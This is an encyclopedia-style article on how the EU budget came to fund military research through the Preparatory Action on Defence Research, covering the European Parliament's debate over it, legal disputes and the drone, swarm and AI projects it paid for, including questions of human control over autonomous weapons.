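# The European Parliament's debate on the Preparatory Action on Defence Research and its consequences for autonomous weapons

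## How the EU budget came to pay for military research

The Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR) was a European Union programme that put about €90 million from the EU's common budgets for 2017 to 2019 into military research. It followed a pilot project of about €1.5 million in the 2015 and 2016 budgets. The European Defence Fund (EDF), a permanent fund worth several billion euros, came next in 2021. Members of the European Parliament, the EU's directly elected assembly, started this sequence and disagreed about it throughout. They disagreed mostly over whether the EU should pay for arms research at all. But some of the projects involved unmanned vehicles and artificial intelligence, and by the time the Parliament and the national governments wrote the law for the permanent fund, they were also arguing about weapons that choose their own targets.

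Until then the EU had funded research only for civil purposes. Horizon 2020, its main research programme for 2014–2020, had a budget of nearly €80 billion, and Article 19(2) of its founding regulation required "an exclusive focus on civil applications". Officials judged a proposal by its objective, according to the *Explanatory note on "exclusive focus on civil applications"*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote for applicants and evaluators. Defence laboratories could take part, and British, Swedish and Norwegian ones had done so under the previous programme, which was also civil. Research on explosives was allowed, as was research on dual-use technologies, which serve both civil and military users, as long as civil uses alone motivated it. But Horizon 2020 could not fund a project designed to meet a military need. The Parliament found a way round that limit in the rules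 of the annual budget.

### Pilot projects and preparatory actions

EU spending normally needs both an entry in the annual budget and a separate law authorising it. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 1998. Since only the Commission may propose EU laws, members of the Parliament who want the EU to fund something new must ordinarily persuade the Commission to draft a law and then wait for it to pass.

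The EU usually needs a law before it can fund a programme, but the Financial Regulation, its budget rulebook, makes an exception for pilot projects and preparatory actions. A pilot project tests whether an action is feasible and useful. A preparatory action comes a step later and prepares proposals for a future programme. Neither needs its own legislation, because both are meant to find out whether legislation is worth having. The Penguin Companion to European Union's *Pilot projects and preparatory actions* quotes the Parliament's description of this as "reversing the usual order", since any law comes after the money.

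In effect, this gives members of the Parliament a power of initiative that they otherwise lack. They can write an idea into the budget as an amendment, and if the amendment survives negotiations with the Council, where the national governments sit, the Commission has money to carry it out. Mazur (2024), in *Pilot projects and preparatory actions in the annual EU budgetary procedure*, notes that the Council and the Commission may also propose such items but very rarely do. She adds that neither pilot projects nor preparatory actions may pay for anything that an existing law already covers. Because Horizon 2020 excluded military research, no EU research law covered it, which helped make it eligible for a pilot project.

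Under this exception, the EU may commit money to a pilot project for at most two consecutive years and to a preparatory action for at most three. This is why the defence pilot was in the budgets for 2015 and 2016 and the PADR in those for 2017 to 2019. All pilot projects together may receive up to €40 million a year. All preparatory actions together may receive up to €100 million a year, of which up to €50 million may go to new ones.

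Most of these items are tiny. The budget agreement for 2016 contained 89 of them, worth €64.9 million in total, or about €730,000 each on average (European Parliament, 2015). The Parliament's budget committee usually votes on the whole package as a block, so a small item can pass without much separate debate. The defence pilot was unremarkable in size by that standard, but the PADR was much larger. Its first-year budget alone equalled half of the yearly ceiling for all new preparatory actions. According to the European Court of Auditors' report on the programme (*De voorbereidende actie inzake defensieonderzoek*, 2023, Dutch edition), its budget was far larger than that of any other pilot project or preparatory action begun between 2014 and 2019.

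### From the first budget line to a permanent fund

The Commission first suggested a preparatory action in 2013, in a policy paper on the defence industry. The heads of state and government backed it that December. Members of the two largest groups in the Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party and the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, found the Commission slow to follow up, and in 2014 they used the negotiations over the 2015 budget to start their own pilot project.

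The pilot project appeared in the 2015 budget as "Pilot project — CSDP research" (CSDP is the Common Security and Defence Policy, the framework for the EU's joint missions abroad). EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2015)11* (2015) shows €1 million in commitments, the sum the EU could promise to recipients, and €500,000 in payments, the cash it could hand over that year. The line was placed in the budget chapter for Horizon 2020 for bookkeeping purposes, but the project was not part of Horizon 2020 or any other research programme.

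On 16 November 2015 the Commission signed a delegation agreement that handed management of the pilot project to the European Defence Agency (EDA), which the EU governments had set up in 2004 to help them develop military capabilities together. The EDA had never before run research with money from the EU budget. Its June 2017 factsheet, *Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR)*, gives 23 March 2016 as the publication date of the call for proposals, with a deadline of 23 June and a total budget of €1.4 million. But the EDA's *Call for Proposals for the Pilot Project on defence research* (2016) is dated 29 April and gives a deadline of 20 May. It sets aside €434,625 for each of two topics and €475,000 for the third, about €1.34 million in total. Consortia submitted 21 bids, with 83 participants from 20 countries. The three winners signed their grant agreements on 28 October 2016 and began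 work in November.

That same month the Commission announced the PADR, with a planned budget of €90 million. The Commission rarely proposes such items itself. The Parliament had taken the initiative with the pilot project, but it returned to the Commission once larger sums were at stake. The Commission adopted the financing decision for the first year on 11 April 2017, as Agence Europe's *Commission allocates €25 million for defence spending in 2017* (2017) reported, and signed a new agreement with the EDA on 31 May. The budget was €25 million for 2017, €40 million for 2018 and €25 million for 2019. Norway, whose companies and institutes could take part, added €2 million. Nine calls over the three years produced 18 projects. One naval project had a budget of €35.4 million, while the fourteen smallest projects shared €22.2 million.

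Two programmes followed, each with its own law. The European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) covered the later stage in which companies turn research into prototypes and equipment, and the EDF combined research and development in one fund.

| Programme | Budget years | EU money | Purpose | Main manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot project | 2015–2016 | €1.4 million | Research | EDA |
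| PADR | 2017–2019 | €90 million | Research | EDA |
| EDIDP | 2019–2020 | €500 million | Development | Commission |
| EDF | 2021–2027 | €7,953 million | Research (€2,651 million) and development (€5,302 million) | Commission |

The EDF figures are those of its launch; in its interim evaluation of the fund the European Commission gives the budget as €7.3 billion.

The EU moved from each trial to the next programme too quickly to learn much from the research. When the Commission announced the PADR, the pilot consortia were holding their first meetings, and their projects did not finish until the first half of 2018. The Commission proposed the EDIDP in June 2017, before the PADR had awarded a single grant, and the EDF a year later. Most of the 18 PADR projects were still running when the Parliament and the Council adopted the EDF Regulation in the spring of 2021, with effect from 1 January.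 The European Court of Auditors concluded that lack of time and modest results had reduced the PADR's value as a testbed. Officials only had time to test procedures, such as how to write a call, whom to trust with evaluating bids, and how to share classified information within a consortium. The auditors judged the PADR useful on those points for the first EDF calls.

### Who decided what

Experts from defence ministries, industry and research institutes first proposed research topics in the EDA's standing technology groups, and the agency merged these into a list of options for the Commission. The Commission then consulted a committee of national representatives, most of them from defence ministries. Officials called it the "as-if" programme committee because the Commission was not legally required to have such a body for a preparatory action but ran it as if the ordinary rules for EU programmes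 applied. The committee worked by consensus, without formal votes. The commissioners then adopted an annual work programme that incorporated its advice and described in detail what each call would fund.

Roger (2017), in *Preparatory Action in the field of Defence Research*, a speech he gave as an EDA director, called this a deliberate mixture of two methods. The governments worked out the options among themselves, as was usual in the EDA, and the Commission made the final choice under EU procedures. He defended the arrangement by arguing that defence ministries are the only buyers of military equipment, so research that ignores their plans has no customer. Companies also contributed at this stage. Ministries regularly discussed possible topics with their national manufacturers, and the European trade association for the aerospace and defence industries published its own priorities for the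 programme in 2015. The auditors thought this dialogue gave the work programmes a valuable basis.

Once the Commission had adopted a work programme, the EDA published the calls, organised the evaluation of the bids, decided which to fund, signed the grants and monitored the work, for a fee of about 5 per cent. The Commission kept overall responsibility and examined the security aspects of each proposal. It also ran one call entirely by itself, an open competition for disruptive technologies in 2019, to try out direct management.

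The chief executive of the European Defence Agency (EDA) told the Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence (SEDE) that experience had dispelled the doubts of three years earlier about whether the agency could do the job (*CE intervention in SEDE Committee on the State of play*, 2019). The agency wanted a place in the EDF, so its account is not neutral, but the ministries and project participants whom the auditors consulted also reported good experiences. The Commission nevertheless manages most of the EDF directly.

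The Parliament had helped start the pilot project, but its part in the Preparatory Action was limited. It voted the money each year together with the Council, and SEDE could summon officials and question them. Members had no seat on the "as-if" committee and no vote on the work programmes or the grants. When Roger spoke to SEDE in January 2017, the Commission had nearly finished the first work programme, which members could comment on but not amend. By the December 2019 hearing, the agency's last calls had closed and evaluators were reading the bids.

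Under the Preparatory Action, a member who objected to a particular kind of research could do little more than vote against the whole budget line or complain to the officials in charge of it. The permanent programmes, the EDIDP and the EDF, needed regulations, which the Parliament and the Council negotiate and adopt jointly. Members could therefore propose amendments to prohibit funding for specific purposes.

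### Two meanings of autonomy

The word "autonomy" has two unrelated senses in the documents and speeches of these years. Strategic autonomy is the EU's ability to act militarily and supply itself without depending on others, while an autonomous machine is one that acts by itself. The European Commission's *Preparatory Action on Defence Research 2018 Calls for proposals and General Annexes* (2018) illustrates the first sense in its call for secure computer chips. The EU depended entirely on foreign suppliers for certain components, and American export rules could restrict what European armed forces did with them. A European supply chain would give the EU more strategic autonomy, whether or not the chips were ever used in autonomous machines.

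In the other sense, autonomy is a machine's ability to perform a function without a human directing it at that moment. A machine can be autonomous in one function and not in another. For example, a remotely piloted aircraft might swerve away from another aircraft by itself while its pilot on the ground still decides where it flies. An unmanned system is a vehicle or platform with no crew aboard, but it need not be autonomous, since a person may steer it remotely the whole time.

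The parliamentary debate was mostly about strategic autonomy, which supporters of the funding promised and opponents also addressed. ENAAT (2017), the European Network Against Arms Trade, which campaigned against the programme, argued that the PADR was unlikely to deliver the "autonomy of decision and action" its supporters expected, because the EU had no common defence strategy for the research to serve. Machine autonomy came in through the projects. The EDA's call for the pilot project uses both senses within a few pages, referring to the "strategic autonomy" of European armed forces in its introduction and to "autonomous swarm systems" in its first topic. Praise for "autonomy" in a speech from this period therefore does not necessarily refer to machines.

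Lethal autonomous weapons, which come up repeatedly in the later dispute, select and attack targets without meaningful human control. An armed drone is not one merely because it has no crew, and a self-driving supply vehicle is not one either. The test of meaningful human control is whether people really decide on the selection and engagement (attack) of targets. The EDF Regulation relies on this test but does not define it.

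The first topic of the pilot call shows why the missing definition matters. It ruled out "purely offensive tasks" for the swarm but listed proposing potential targets among the tasks bidders might consider. If a soldier examines the evidence before deciding whether to attack a target the machine proposes, a human has made the decision. It is much less clear that human control is meaningful when the soldier has two seconds and no independent information, even though a human still presses the button.

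## The case for and against the funding in Parliament

On 25 January 2017, SEDE members questioned two officials preparing the PADR, Philippe Brunet of the Commission and Denis Roger of the EDA. Parliament had already approved the first year's funding, and the first calls for proposals were still months away. According to Science|Business' *Commission confirms the aim of new EU military R&D programme* (2017), a news report on the hearing, Brunet told members that the programme was fundamentally about developing weapons made in Europe. It would pay for drone demonstrators (working models built to prove a technology) and equipment for "the soldier of the future". He said that Europe could either make its own weapons or buy them from countries such as the United States and India, and that national governments had given the Commission a mandate for the first option.

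Brunet also warned that some documents were too sensitive for the usual procedure, in which the Commission consults committees of experts. Roger added that only the national governments would see certain files.

Michael Gahler, a German member of the European People's Party (EPP), said he was delighted that the EU had come this far. Ana Gomes, a Portuguese member of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), pointed to Donald Trump, who had become US president five days earlier and had called NATO obsolete. She argued that Europe had to be able to protect itself, and that if it looked the other way "we are doomed". Sabine Lösing, a German member of the far-left group GUE/NGL, refused to accept "an industry-led programme" and objected that the Commission had put nobody from civil society or the peace movement on its advisory group.

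Bodil Valero, a Swedish member of the Greens/EFA group, did not reject the programme but made transparency a condition. She said the EU had to work transparently because many people would be happy to see it collapse, and that citizens did not have the access to the EDA that they wanted. Roger replied that the agency published press releases and regular reports on its website, and that the average European would welcome more protection. This hardly answered her concern, since the agency chooses what to put in its press releases.

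### Gahler's case and ENAAT's

Gahler (2016) had set out the supporters' argument the year before in *The added value of EU defence research*. Gahler accepted that national governments are primarily responsible for defence and would be expected to pay for the research. But they had been cutting their research budgets without coordination, while Russia and China planned large increases. No member state could still maintain every kind of force needed for high-intensity war. Europeans had fought in coalitions in Afghanistan, Libya and Mali, and France had invoked the EU's mutual defence clause after the Paris attacks of 2015. Gahler argued that if the EU was ready to send soldiers abroad, it owed them equipment good enough to protect them and give them an advantage over an enemy, and that any profit for the arms industry was a by-product.

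ENAAT rejected the idea that better weapons would make Europeans safer. Its position paper of 30 August 2016, *Why the EU should not subsidy military research*, urged members to strike the PADR from the 2017 budget. The network pointed out that one EU peace instrument had €25.5 million over four years for mediation, dialogue and reconciliation by local groups abroad. The PADR was to receive about as much in its first year. The comparison shows how little the EU spent on mediation, but not that more mediation would have protected anyone from the Russian army, which was Gahler's worry.

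ENAAT also objected that members had to decide on the PADR before the EDA had awarded any pilot grants. A supporter of EU defence could share this objection.

Gahler also answered critics who called military research unethical. He argued that national governments and parliaments had ratified the Treaty of Lisbon, which includes a common defence policy, so every policy in the treaty had to count as ethical. This is his weakest argument, because ratification shows that governments consented to having a defence policy, not that a particular weapon is acceptable. He added that funded research would have to respect ethical principles and national, EU and international law, but did not say who would check this.

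### Whether the treaties allow it

Under Article 41(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU budget pays for the common foreign and security policy, except for "expenditure arising from operations having military or defence implications". Gahler argued that this exception covers only the cost of a military operation outside the EU, and that the EU is free to spend on the military before and after one. Horizon 2020's restriction to civil research was a political compromise that lawmakers could change, and the treaty provisions on research policy cover "all Union activities".

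Opponents disputed this from early on. Lösing and Wagner (2017) argued in a German political journal that the plans for a common armaments budget had no legal basis. GUE/NGL then commissioned an opinion from Andreas Fischer-Lescano, a law professor in Bremen. In *Legal Issues Relating to the Establishment of a European Defence Fund (EDF)*, Fischer-Lescano (2018) examined the proposal for the permanent fund, but his reading of Article 41(2) would also apply to the PADR.

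He first considered the possibility that the fund's main aim is defence, as its name suggests. It would then belong to foreign and security policy, where the treaty makes the EDA responsible for supporting defence research and Article 41(2) keeps the cost off the EU budget. The article's word "implications", he argued, requires only a loose connection with defence. A protocol on Denmark's opt-out from defence policy supports this reading, because it treats the EDA's work as having "defence implications".

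The Commission maintained that the main aim was to help industry. Fischer-Lescano replied that, even if so, the articles on the EDA would displace those on industry and research, because a specific treaty provision takes precedence over a general one. The Commission could not rely on both sets of articles together either, because foreign policy decisions need unanimity among the governments and industrial policy needs only a qualified majority.

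The first half of this argument depends heavily on the word "operation", which in ordinary English does not cover a research grant. Fischer-Lescano relied on the German version of the treaty, which uses the much broader term "measures". He also cited a German commentator, Brauneck, who holds that the clause covers only spending connected with military operations. The second half does not depend on that word and is harder to dismiss. If the treaty assigns defence research to one body, the Commission needs a reason to fund it by another route. The best reply is Article 179(3) of the EU's other main treaty, which requires all EU research activities to follow the ordinary rules for research policy. Fischer-Lescano acknowledged that legal scholars see an unresolved conflict between that article and those on the EDA.

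In 2016 Gahler wrote that the EU could fund only research and technology, up to and including demonstrators, because developing military capabilities remained a matter for the member states. The EU soon went beyond that limit. The EDIDP and most of the EDF pay for development, so his argument for funding research is not enough to justify those programmes.

The dispute continued after the PADR ended. Once the EDF existed, GUE/NGL called its basis in industrial policy a trick to circumvent Article 41(2), and the German party Die Linke took the argument to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 2021. Opponents of military spending are not the only ones who see a difficulty. Finabel (2026), a paper from a body through which European armies cooperate, describes the fund as one of the ways the EU has stretched its legal boundaries.

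### The Group of Personalities

Lösing's complaint about industry concerned the Group of Personalities, which the industry commissioner, Elżbieta Bieńkowska, convened in March 2015 to advise on the PADR and on what should follow it. The group had sixteen members and met three times. When a journalist claimed that industry had written the group's report for itself, Gahler, who was a member, called this "complete nonsense" and wrote that only six of the sixteen represented the defence industry. ENAAT counted nine who came from the industry or from research organisations that stood to benefit.

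The membership list in the Group of Personalities' *European Defence Research* (2016) explains the difference. Six members were chief executives of the arms companies Airbus, BAE Systems, Finmeccanica, Indra, MBDA and Saab. A seventh managed an aerospace supplier and chaired a group in the industry's trade association. Two more headed TNO and Fraunhofer, Dutch and German institutes for applied research. The rest were five serving or former politicians and two people from think tanks. Gahler's figure is right for the large arms companies, but ENAAT's better measures how many members had an interest in the money.

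The group's requests closely resembled what followed. It recommended €75–100 million for the PADR, and the Commission planned €90 million. For 2021–2027, the group wanted at least €3.5 billion for research. In November 2016, members of the Parliament called for at least €500 million a year, or €3.5 billion over seven years, and the Commission used that figure in its plan the same month. The group also wanted grants to cover all direct costs, plus more than 25 per cent for additional costs. ENAAT described this as "125% funding coverage", which is misleading because the extra money was for costs not counted as direct. But ENAAT was right that civil research projects often got less.

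The European Commission called the group very important in shaping its plans, but the companies on it did not necessarily invent the programme, since the heads of state and government had endorsed a preparatory action more than a year before the group first met. Critics trace the industry's influence back further. Pere Brunet notes in *The European Defence Fund* (2024), a report for a Barcelona peace research centre, that the industry's trade association was already asking for substantial EU research money in 2010.

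ENAAT complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions, that the Commission had left the advisory group off its public register of expert groups. In *Decision in case 811/2017/EA* (2018), the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found no maladministration, because the rules on expert groups did not really fit a body that included serving politicians. She still thought the Commission should have applied equivalent standards of transparency, especially because companies represented in the group could apply for the funding, and some later received it. She wrote that it "defies common sense" that adding a politician to an advisory body should free the Commission from those standards. Statewatch's *EU Commission promises transparency for all groups influencing EU policy* (2019) reported that the Commission agreed in March 2019, three years after the group had dissolved,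 to publish the group's documents.

### What members could check

ENAAT told members in 2016 that they were voting "a blank cheque". The Commission intended to settle the grant conditions in December, after the budget debate and probably after the final vote. The Parliament's industry committee had voted on its budget amendments on 12 July without debate, and according to ENAAT some members did not have the right document in front of them.

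The network also questioned the advice members were getting. Frédéric Mauro, a lawyer who advised clients in the defence sector, wrote the Parliament's own study on defence research with Klaus Thoma, who had been an aide to Fraunhofer's president in the Group of Personalities. ENAAT complained that SEDE invited no critic to speak when it discussed the study and the planned programme in March and May 2016. Gahler relied on the study for his legal argument and for his account of the decline in research, so the supporters' evidence was less independent than its official origin suggested, although these connections do not make the study wrong.

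At the January hearing, Roger assured members that parliamentary control would apply as soon as the EDA received money from the EU budget. He said some governments disliked this, but those were the rules. He was describing control over how the agency used its funds. Valero and ENAAT also wanted to know who chose the research and why, and the secrecy mattered more for that question. Members could ask whether the EDA had spent a grant properly and still not see the papers in which governments had argued for one topic over another.

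EUobserver's *Obscurity surrounds EU military fund's expert groups* also found very little public information about the two groups advising on the PADR, and reported that the Commission was struggling to find enough suitable experts for one of them. Some secrecy is unavoidable in military research because governments will not discuss gaps in their defences in public, but that is a poor reason for withholding the names of advisers or the dates of their meetings. In 2018 and 2019 the Parliament itself voted on how much scrutiny of the permanent fund to give up.

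### Whether EU money adds to national research

Both sides accepted that national research spending had fallen. Roger put the drop at 30 per cent in real terms over a decade, and the Group of Personalities gave 27.6 per cent for 2006–2013. Supporters concluded that the EU should provide funding. Roger told SEDE that this funding would add to national research and was "certainly not a substitute" for it.

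ENAAT drew the opposite conclusion from much the same figures. Joint research projects between EU countries had fallen by 40 per cent in those years, much more than research as a whole. Governments short of money had therefore cut cooperation first, and the network saw no reason why an EU grant should change their priorities. They might instead use the EU budget to replace national spending they had promised NATO. The Group of Personalities acknowledged part of this problem when it called for an approach that would "maintain (and possibly increase)" national investment, but its recommendation did not bind governments.

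The PADR was too small to settle whether EU funding would replace national spending. EU countries were spending just under €8 billion a year on defence research, according to Science|Business' *New defence fund approved by MEPs* (2016), so €25 million was about 0.3 per cent of the total, too little for any government to cut its own budget much in response. The programme was large only compared with joint research. Roger said that EDA projects had come to about €1 billion over twelve years, or some €83 million a year, and the PADR added an average of €30 million a year. The risk that governments would cut their own spending became serious only with the €500 million a year proposed for the next stage.

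In the resolution summarised in the European Parliament's *2017 general budget*, members also insisted that new initiatives should not come at the expense of existing programmes, and worried that the PADR would have to be funded from a budget with no spare money. ENAAT had also cited limited funds as a reason to drop the programme.

### The votes before 2018

The Parliament first backed a preparatory action in a resolution on the defence industry of 21 November 2013, for which Gahler wrote the report. Opponents could contest the funding itself in the 2017 budget. The European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2016) lists two amendments on what appear to be the budget lines for the PADR and the pilot project. Members rejected both by more than two to one. The record identifies the amendments only by number, so it does not show who tabled them or what they would have changed, but the most likely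 explanation is that they were meant to remove the funding.

| Date | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2016 | Amendment on the apparent PADR line | 185 | 503 | 10 |
| 26 October 2016 | Amendment on the apparent pilot project line | 173 | 515 | 10 |
| 26 October 2016 | Resolution on the 2017 budget | 446 | 184 | 60 |
| 22 November 2016 | Resolution on a European defence union | 369 | 255 | 70 |
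| 1 December 2016 | Final 2017 budget | 438 | 194 | 7 |
| March 2017 | Resolution on defence under the Lisbon Treaty | 360 | 212 | 48 |

The European Parliament's *2017 general budget* (2016) gives the December result, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Defence* gives the March 2017 result. The European Parliament's *European defence union* lists 359 votes in favour of the defence union resolution, but Agence Europe and Singh (2016), in *EU defence*, both give 369, so the lower figure is probably a mistake.

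The two budget votes are weak evidence of members' views on defence research, which was a tiny part of what they were approving. The November resolution is better evidence, because it explicitly called for the PADR and a large successor. It passed with 53 per cent of the votes cast, counting abstentions. Gahler supported it for the EPP. Tonino Picula, who followed the file for the S&D, also wanted closer cooperation but insisted that defence would remain a national responsibility.

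Not all of the opponents were against military spending. Lösing rejected the resolution because she wanted the EU to remain civilian and thought it would benefit the arms industry. Geoffrey Van Orden, a British Conservative who spoke for the European Conservatives and Reformists, feared that an EU defence policy would separate Europe from the United States, which he said Russia had long wanted. Counting both groups together overstates how many members opposed paying for weapons.

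### Drones, robots and machine autonomy

Very little of this argument concerned autonomous machines. Brunet mentioned drone demonstrators at the January hearing, but in the reported exchange nobody asked how much such a drone might decide on its own. Gahler's article uses "autonomy" only to mean strategic autonomy. None of the twelve numbered objections in ENAAT's position paper is about drones or autonomous weapons. In its November 2016 resolution, the Parliament treated unmanned systems as an industrial opportunity and wanted the major companies brought together to develop a European drone industry.

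Researchers outside the Parliament raised the subject more directly in a pledge, apparently from 2017, that the International Peace Bureau's *EU Money for military research* reproduces. They accused the EU of giving priority under the PADR to "highly controversial research", such as the development of robotic weapon systems, and feared a global race in these technologies and exports to repressive governments. They named no project to support the charge, and a drone demonstrator may carry only cameras. They also asked the EU to stop funding all military research, so they were not proposing a rule specific to autonomous weapons.

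In June 2018, ENAAT's *Over 700 researchers call on colleagues to speak out* (2018) announced the launch of the campaign Researchers for Peace. More than 700 scientists and academics had signed by then, and the number later reached 1,035, according to The Brussels Times' *Academics oppose European military research programme*. On 29 November 2018 the EDA held its annual conference under the title "From Unmanned to Autonomous Systems", and 177 European scientists published a letter against the EU's military turn. According to ENAAT's *EU Defence Agency annual meeting* (2018), they now named "the potential development of autonomous weapons" as a danger, as well as the amount being spent.

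## What the funded projects did with unmanned and autonomous systems

The researchers who signed the 2017 pledge accused the EU of prioritising robotic weapon systems. They were right that robots had priority, but whether the EU was paying for weapons depends on what the machines did. At least four of the 18 PADR projects dealt mainly with unmanned systems, and together they received about €40 million, or 44 per cent of the programme's €90 million. The three pilot grants also went to work on drones or robots, according to the European Defence Agency's *2016 List of Beneficiaries of the Pilot Project* (2016).

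| Project | Programme | EU grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSWARM | Pilot project | €434,000 | Drones and ground robots guarding a camp |
| SPIDER | Pilot project | €433,225 | Locating people inside buildings |
| TRAWA | Pilot project | €433,292 | Collision avoidance for remotely piloted aircraft |
| OCEAN2020 | PADR, 2017 call | €35.48 million | Unmanned craft in naval surveillance and interdiction |
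| AIDED | PADR, 2019 call | €1.546 million | Robots that search for explosives |
| ARTUS | PADR, 2019 call | €1.5 million | Ground robots supporting infantry |
| INTERACT | PADR, 2019 call | €1.5 million | Common standards for unmanned systems |

### The pilot projects

Of the three pilot projects, EuroSWARM came closest to a machine that picks out targets. Its scenario was a military camp in hilly country near a battlefield. Cheap ground sensors would raise the alarm when a person, vehicle or animal approached, and a swarm of drones and ground robots would investigate. *Autonomous Unmanned Heterogeneous Vehicles for Persistent Monitoring* (Lappas, Shin and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that ran the swarm. It assigned vehicles to targets, combined the sensor data, kept the vehicles from colliding and estimated how threatening each target was.

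To assign the targets, the researchers scored each set of tasks a vehicle might receive. One part of the score, f1, rose when the vehicle's camera suited the target. An infrared camera, for example, suits soldiers on foot because their bodies give off heat. The other part, f2, fell when one vehicle had too many tasks. The total was α1f1 + α2f2, with both weights set at 0.5. Comparing every possible allocation takes too long in a large swarm, so the algorithm started by giving every task to every vehicle. It then repeatedly dropped the assignments whose removal lowered the score least, until each task had one vehicle. In a simulation with two drones, three enemy soldiers and two enemy vehicles, it found the best allocation after 36 calculations, while an exhaustive search needed 243.

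The threat estimate was meant to alert a human commander to suspicious vehicles, and it used only their movements. Software turned each vehicle's track into a string of characters, in which "444000" meant braking and then stopping or creeping along. A neural network trained on 20,000 such strings rated how normal each one looked, and the researchers built a faster lookup table from its ratings. In a simulation, a vehicle that circled the base and then stopped got a rating close to 0 (abnormal), while one that drove past stayed close to 1 (normal).

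All the training strings were artificial. The lookup table agreed with the network, within a tolerance of 20 per cent, on about 85 per cent of the test strings, but this does not show how often either would be right about a real driver. People also had to decide in advance what counted as suspicious, since stopping is normal in traffic but may not be normal outside a military base.

The outdoor trial at Cranfield University's airport in February 2018 was modest and involved no weapons. Small commercial drones, the lightest weighing 500 grams, and a wheeled robot searched an area 100 metres square for stationary objects and other small robots. In one run the estimated probability that the swarm had detected all the targets rose to 1.

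SPIDER was designed for soldiers about to enter a building in urban combat or a hostage rescue. Radar outside the walls picked up human movement while a ground robot filmed the interior. Software mapped the rooms and detected people from the video, then combined the results with the radar data for soldiers at a control station. Infantry tried the system in a simulated assault, and the European Defence Agency's *Sensor Platform & network for Indoor Deployment and Exterior-based Radiofrequency (SPIDER)* calls the technology promising. The agency gave no error rates and did not report whether a soldier steered the robot. The system only located people, so soldiers still had to work out who was a hostage.

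TRAWA worked on standards for systems that detect other aircraft near a drone, and did not build a robot. Its leader, the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, explained that the drone's pilot then carries out any manoeuvre needed to avoid a collision. The European Defence Agency's *TRAWA* lists the results as six standardisation documents and some simulation software, which the project handed to EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards.

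### OCEAN2020

OCEAN2020, led by the Italian arms company Leonardo, took about 39 per cent of the PADR budget. The European Defence Agency's 2019 factsheet, *OCEAN2020*, gives 42 partners in all, but its later grant sheet, *Open Cooperation for European mAritime awareNess (OCEAN2020)*, lists Leonardo and 42 others. The extra participant is probably the German defence ministry, which comes last on the final list and was not in the original proposal.

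Six of the recipients were organisations, or subsidiaries of organisations, whose heads had sat on the Group of Personalities: Leonardo (then called Finmeccanica), Saab, Indra, the German branch of the missile maker MBDA, Fraunhofer and TNO. Together they received €18.2 million, just over half the grant. This supports ENAAT's complaint that the advisers had an interest in the money, although it would have been hard to run a European naval project of this size without most of these organisations.

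The project connected unmanned aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles to warships and command centres. Their data fed a "recognised maritime picture", a shared and constantly updated view of what is happening at sea. The project's description included interdiction as well as surveillance, although the title of the call mentioned only "enhanced situational awareness". Interdiction means stopping a ship from reaching its destination by ordering it to halt, boarding it or, as a last resort, firing on it. Under the proposal, the project would also integrate "effectors", a military term for equipment that acts on a target, including guns and missiles. Critics had reason to notice both terms, because a project limited to surveillance would need neither interdiction nor effectors.

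The first demonstration took place in the Gulf of Taranto, off southern Italy, in November 2019. *Collaborative Manned-Unmanned Naval Research Project Tested* (Ball, 2019) lists nine unmanned craft, including four aircraft and three surface vessels. The organisers planned to link national command centres in Rome, Cartagena, Athens and Lisbon to a prototype EU centre at the EDA in Brussels, which would assemble the common picture.

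The second demonstration took place off southern Sweden on 25 and 26 August 2021. Armada International's *Second EDA OCEAN2020 demonstration tests 12 unmanned systems against variety of threats* (2021) reports that four naval vessels and an observation satellite were involved alongside the 12 unmanned systems. Saab (2021), which led the event, had announced 13 unmanned vehicles. In the first of two scenarios, the vehicles were to gather information on two high-speed boats and "later engage an enemy threat". In the second, they were to deal with dummy mines and an underwater vehicle acting as a submarine.

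Defence Redefined's *OCEAN 2020 second sea demonstration complete* lists what the consortium said it had achieved. A squad of underwater vehicles had shown "collaborative autonomy", meaning that they coordinated their work among themselves. Software at the Brussels centre had analysed video from the unmanned craft to detect and classify surface targets automatically. The list gives no figures for how often the software misclassified a vessel and does not mention the use of any weapon.

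The simulations that accompanied the sea trials included weapons. In March 2021, laboratories in six countries ran the third and last simulation, which included the use of "gun and missile systems on unmanned air and surface vehicles", according to the European Defence Agency's *Third simulation trial for OCEAN2020 project* (2021). The missiles were for neutralising high-speed surface threats, according to the project's website, OCEAN2020. Army Recognition's *OCEAN2020 project launches third simulation trial* (2021), which reprints the agency's announcement, adds that simulation allowed scenarios that would be almost impossible at sea.

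The opponents have a real case, because the EU budget paid researchers to model armed unmanned craft in a project that officials presented mainly as surveillance. But the agency did not report whether a person or a program chose the targets and fired the simulated missiles. If a person did both, the craft were armed drones, not lethal autonomous weapons.

### The 2019 calls

The last PADR work programme, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Decision* (2019), included a topic on artificial intelligence that invited research applying AI "in any part of the military capability spectrum". The fields it listed as promising included "intelligent and autonomous unmanned systems and swarms", cyber defence, logistics and training. The topic description did not limit how autonomous a weapon could be.

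The Commission required applicants to assess the ethical, legal and societal impact of their proposals for the topics on AI and on augmenting soldiers' capacities. For long-range precision strike, in the same call, it required an assessment only "when applicable". This is a strange order of priorities, since the strike topic was the one explicitly about hitting targets. Applicants also carried out the mandatory assessments themselves, so these could not replace an independent review.

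AIDED, a project to find mines and improvised bombs, won the AI topic. The European Defence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Explosive Devices (AIDED)* describes software that combines readings from ground-penetrating radar, metal-sensing coils, thermal cameras and a laser instrument, so that one sensor can help correct another's false alarms. Other software would plan the search and coordinate the robots to quickly find a safe path through a dangerous area.

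At the final demonstration in Belgium on 7 September 2023, a drone and two ground robots searched for mock explosives in rural and urban settings. Army Recognition's *EDA-monitored Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Explosive Devices project goes forward* calls the search completely autonomous but also reports problems with damp soil, high temperatures, the robots' own movements and the precision of their navigation. Janes (2023) puts the technology at readiness level 3–4 out of 9, roughly between a proof of concept and a laboratory test. The work continued under the EDF with AIDEDex, which, according to Royal Military Academy's *Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Explosive Ordnance Extended*, builds on AIDED and still aims to detect explosives.

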